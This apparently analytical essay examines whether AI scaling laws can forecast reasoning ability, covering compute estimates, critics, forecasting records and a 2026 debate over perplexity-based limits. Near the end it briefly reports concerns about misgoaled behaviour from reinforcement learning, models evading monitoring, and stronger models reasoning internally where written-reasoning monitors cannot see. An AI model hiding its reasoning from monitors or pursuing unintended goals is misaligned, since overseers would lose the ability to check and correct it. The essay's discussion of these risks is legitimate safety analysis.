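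Take an ideal judge who knows the probability that human writers give each token and the probability that the model gives it. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by

P_human(token) / P_model(token)

If a human did write it, the logarithm of the odds grows by the average of ln P_human − ln P_model per token. The first part averages −E, where E is the true entropy of the text, and the second averages the model's loss L. The evidence per token is therefore

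δ = L − E

which is the reducible loss. A judge who starts with even odds and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100), or 4.6 nats, of evidence. That takes about

k = ln(100)/δ

tokens. Yuxi Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes this as a sequential test of two hypotheses, human and machine, in which halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs.

With the constants printed in 2022, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats, so the judge would need about 19 tokens, roughly one sentence, to identify the model's text. With the refitted constants, the loss is about 0.16 nats and the judge would need about 30 tokens.

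Now suppose the model has to last for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long research paper. Then δ has to be 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046 nats. At the best split of compute, the share of δ that comes from limited size is β/(α+β), and the share from limited data is α/(α+β). Setting A/N^α and B/D^β equal to those amounts gives

N = [A(α+β)/(βδ)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α+β)/(αδ)]^(1/β)

and C is 6ND:

| Tokens before detection | Compute, constants as printed in 2022 | Compute, 2024 refit | Ratio |
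|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 50 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 × 10^34 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^32 FLOP | 400 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10^41 FLOP | 8.9 × 10^37 FLOP | 3,300 |

At 10,000 tokens, the estimates from the two sets of constants differ by a factor of about 3,300, nearly all of it from the data term. The printed constants require 1.5 × 10^22 training tokens and the refit constants require 1.1 × 10^19, while the model sizes differ by a factor of only about 2.3. Even the smaller dataset is about 8 million times the size of Chinchilla's.

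The result is also extremely sensitive to the judge's skill. A real expert doesn't know the exact probabilities. If the expert picks up only a tenth of the available evidence, the model can have ten times the reducible loss and still last as long. That alone cuts the required compute by a factor of 400,000 with the refit and about 3 million with the printed constants.

### What the fit does not supply

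The calculation treats the fitted constant E as the entropy of human text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, can reach in the limit. The best reply is that a sufficiently flexible family of networks, given unlimited size and data, should approach the true entropy, so E may equal that entropy for transformers.

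Even if that reply is correct, it may not be enough to defend the forecast, because δ is so small. The fitted floor moved by 0.12 nats between the two fits, more than 250 times the target of 0.00046. If the true entropy were only 0.01 nats below the fitted floor, a judge would need about 460 tokens to detect a model that had reached that floor, however much compute its developers had used.

The exponents would also have to hold far outside the measured range. The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 16 orders of magnitude below the refit's estimate. The loss applies to a mixture of web pages, books and code, but the judge reads scientific papers, and the commenter saw no reason why the loss should be the same on both. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest using scaling laws for particular tasks, which would help, but somebody would first have to measure those laws.

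Even if the fit were perfectly reliable, a forecast would still have to justify the step from imitating human writing to reasoning. A model could match human writers exactly except at one decisive step in every 10,000 tokens, where a person would certainly write the right thing and the model would do so with a probability of 1%. That step would add −ln(0.01), or 4.6 nats, which is all the excess loss the target allows over those 10,000 tokens. The model would therefore meet the target on average while getting the decisive step wrong 99% of the time.

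Conversely, a system may reason well without imitating anyone. As the commenter points out, people are probably much worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model, so reasoning like a person can't require a very low loss. Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound on the compute needed, a much safer claim than a point estimate. But the bound may be too loose to be useful. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Even with the refit, the bound for 10,000 tokens is nearly a trillion times higher.

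Barnett's post introducing the idea, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, calls it very speculative and says it will most likely be useless for forecasting, though it may be a better foundation than the existing alternatives. The later *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the research group Epoch AI, nevertheless used it to produce a probability distribution over dates for transformative AI. It concludes that current trends would probably produce AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth within several decades, but warns readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view.

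### Effective compute

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to allow for better algorithms. Forecasters usually multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor and treat the product, called effective compute, as if it were all spent on an older training method. If a new method needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same loss, a run that uses it for 10^25 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

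Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published since 2012, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They estimated that the switch to transformers reduced this compute by a factor of about 7, with a range of roughly 3 to 46. A change of architecture thus enters the forecast as a single number, just as a better optimizer would.

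A new architecture's gain at one compute budget carries over to another only if its scaling exponent matches the old architecture's. In Gundlach et al.'s fits, the transformer's exponent differs from the LSTM's. A forecaster who took the gain their curves imply for an LSTM budget of 10^16 FLOP and applied it at 10^22 FLOP would underestimate the transformer's advantage by a factor of nearly 50.

A scale-dependent gain also makes it hard to separate algorithmic progress from growth in training compute. With Gundlach's exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, LSTM-equivalent compute grows as the 1.39th power of the compute used to train transformers. If training compute rises by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute rises by 0.69. The extra 0.19 looks like algorithmic progress, but it requires no new invention and would disappear if training compute stopped growing. A forecaster who adds Aschenbrenner's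 two rates, 0.5 and 0.5, assumes they are independent. Gundlach's networks were very small, so the size of this effect is quite uncertain.

Effective compute has another problem as a measure of reasoning, because researchers usually define it by equal loss. Reinforcement learning after pretraining does not change the pretraining loss, so by that definition its efficiency factor is 1, however much it raises test scores. Aschenbrenner puts such gains in a separate category, unhobbling, but a forecaster then has to convert unhobbling into compute, and can't derive that conversion from any scaling law for loss.

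### The critics and the best replies to them

In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law did for computer chips, and that the quantities that improve with scale don't measure comprehension. The trend has continued so far. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's measurements on held-out code as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

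Marcus's broader pessimism about comprehension has held up poorly. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy". Marcus's logical point that a measure of prediction isn't a measure of comprehension still stands, though. The systems that made the progress also had a great deal of training besides prediction.

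In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist predicted more specifically that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 isn't, and that their abstract reasoning would remain weak relative to their other abilities and achieve little. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest areas, so the prediction was badly wrong about what developers would build on top of language models. It is harder to say whether it was wrong about larger language models with no later training, since developers now add that training.

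François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. With enough data, a developer can train a system to do any fixed task well, so a rising score needn't mean rising intelligence. Each ARC puzzle therefore uses a new rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples.

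An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC in December 2024, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that AI systems can handle unfamiliar problems, but it is no defence of the pretraining laws, because the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. The result supports Chollet's narrower criticism that scaling up pretraining wouldn't solve the puzzles.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that all n tokens stay on course is (1 − e)^n. This is the p^k calculation applied to tokens, and it also ignores models' ability to detect and correct mistakes. Even where Laber et al. found roughly exponential decay, larger models could go much further before failing.

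LeCun also argued, in a 2022 position paper, that predicting tokens isn't enough for a system to learn and plan as animals and people do. They learn how the world behaves and plan by imagining the results of their actions, which LeCun thinks requires predicting abstract descriptions of the world. The argument now looks weak for mathematics and programming, since people can write down nearly everything relevant to them. It is stronger for physical tasks. If it is right, scaling laws could hold perfectly for text and still be of little use for predicting how well a robot can plan.

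Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to promote scaling, but later argued that pretraining in its existing form would end. In a December 2024 talk, he compared data to a fossil fuel, saying that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. A year later, he said that models generalize far worse than people do and that the field would have to return to research on new ideas.

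Sutskever's claim that pretraining was coming to an end looks premature, because OpenAI's own figures show its loss falling much faster since early 2026 than before. But they don't show that the old methods caused the faster fall. Commenting on the data in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, Sutskever was still right that pretraining needed new ideas.

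### The forecasting record

Progress has been faster than almost anyone expected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They used a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

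Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts were also too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some examples, with one forecast that erred the other way:

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
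| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI 2027: quantitative milestones for 2025 | on schedule | about 65% of the predicted pace |

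The last row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of a very rapid takeoff. Later data raised the figure to about 75%.

The measured tasks may also not represent reasoning in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than the benchmarks do, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence gives some support to doubts that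 skill transfers evenly across tasks, but little to predictions of stagnation.

Todd names four drivers of this progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). All four have improved at once, so the overall speed of progress doesn't show how much each contributed.

A chart of capability against training compute can't settle the question either. Suppose time horizons grow by one order of magnitude a year and training compute grows by half an order of magnitude. Their log-log plot is a straight line with a slope of 2, which looks like a scaling law. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will produce a straight line, even if they are unrelated.

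It is more informative to look for periods when loss and capability changed at different rates, and there have been two.

In the first case, capabilities began improving faster without a matching acceleration in the fall of the loss. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

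In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Cotra and Denain find that the loss began falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. But two broad capability indices show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not capture this difference.

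The 2026 drop may have simpler causes. The test set is small, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, though this couldn't explain a break in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI helping to develop AI.

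The recent progress of Anthropic's models is another reason not to forecast from compute alone. Their benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. As of October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A forecaster with a perfect scaling law and perfect knowledge of future compute would have missed the acceleration without a separate prediction about algorithms.

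### The dispute over perplexity limits

The argument about what a model's loss measures became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning would be one example of the required progress. Pachocki's case rests on the idea of latent capabilities, a version of the view that scaling laws describe reasoning in general.

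Perplexity has practical advantages as a limit. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. Companies can also compare their models' perplexity directly if they use the same test set and tokenizer. According to thezvi, Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

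Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but said that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most relevant one here is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家 lists the figures that Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

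| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller rise, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

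The table is still consistent with loss affecting scores. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as we would expect if better pretraining improves a model and the two models had similar later training. That similarity is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the later training. Pachocki can also describe o3 as making better use of abilities that GPT-4o already had. But someone setting a limit has little reason to care whether training added a capability or made an existing one usable.

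Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing how they train it, with almost no downside. They could also shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to train models to pursue the wrong goals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

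One point in Kaplan's reply strengthens the case for watching pretraining loss. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without showing it in the written steps that developers monitor. Benchmarks of finished models measure this hidden ability together with what the model works out in writing. Pretraining loss depends on a single pass per token, so it may be one of the few measures that track the hidden ability separately.
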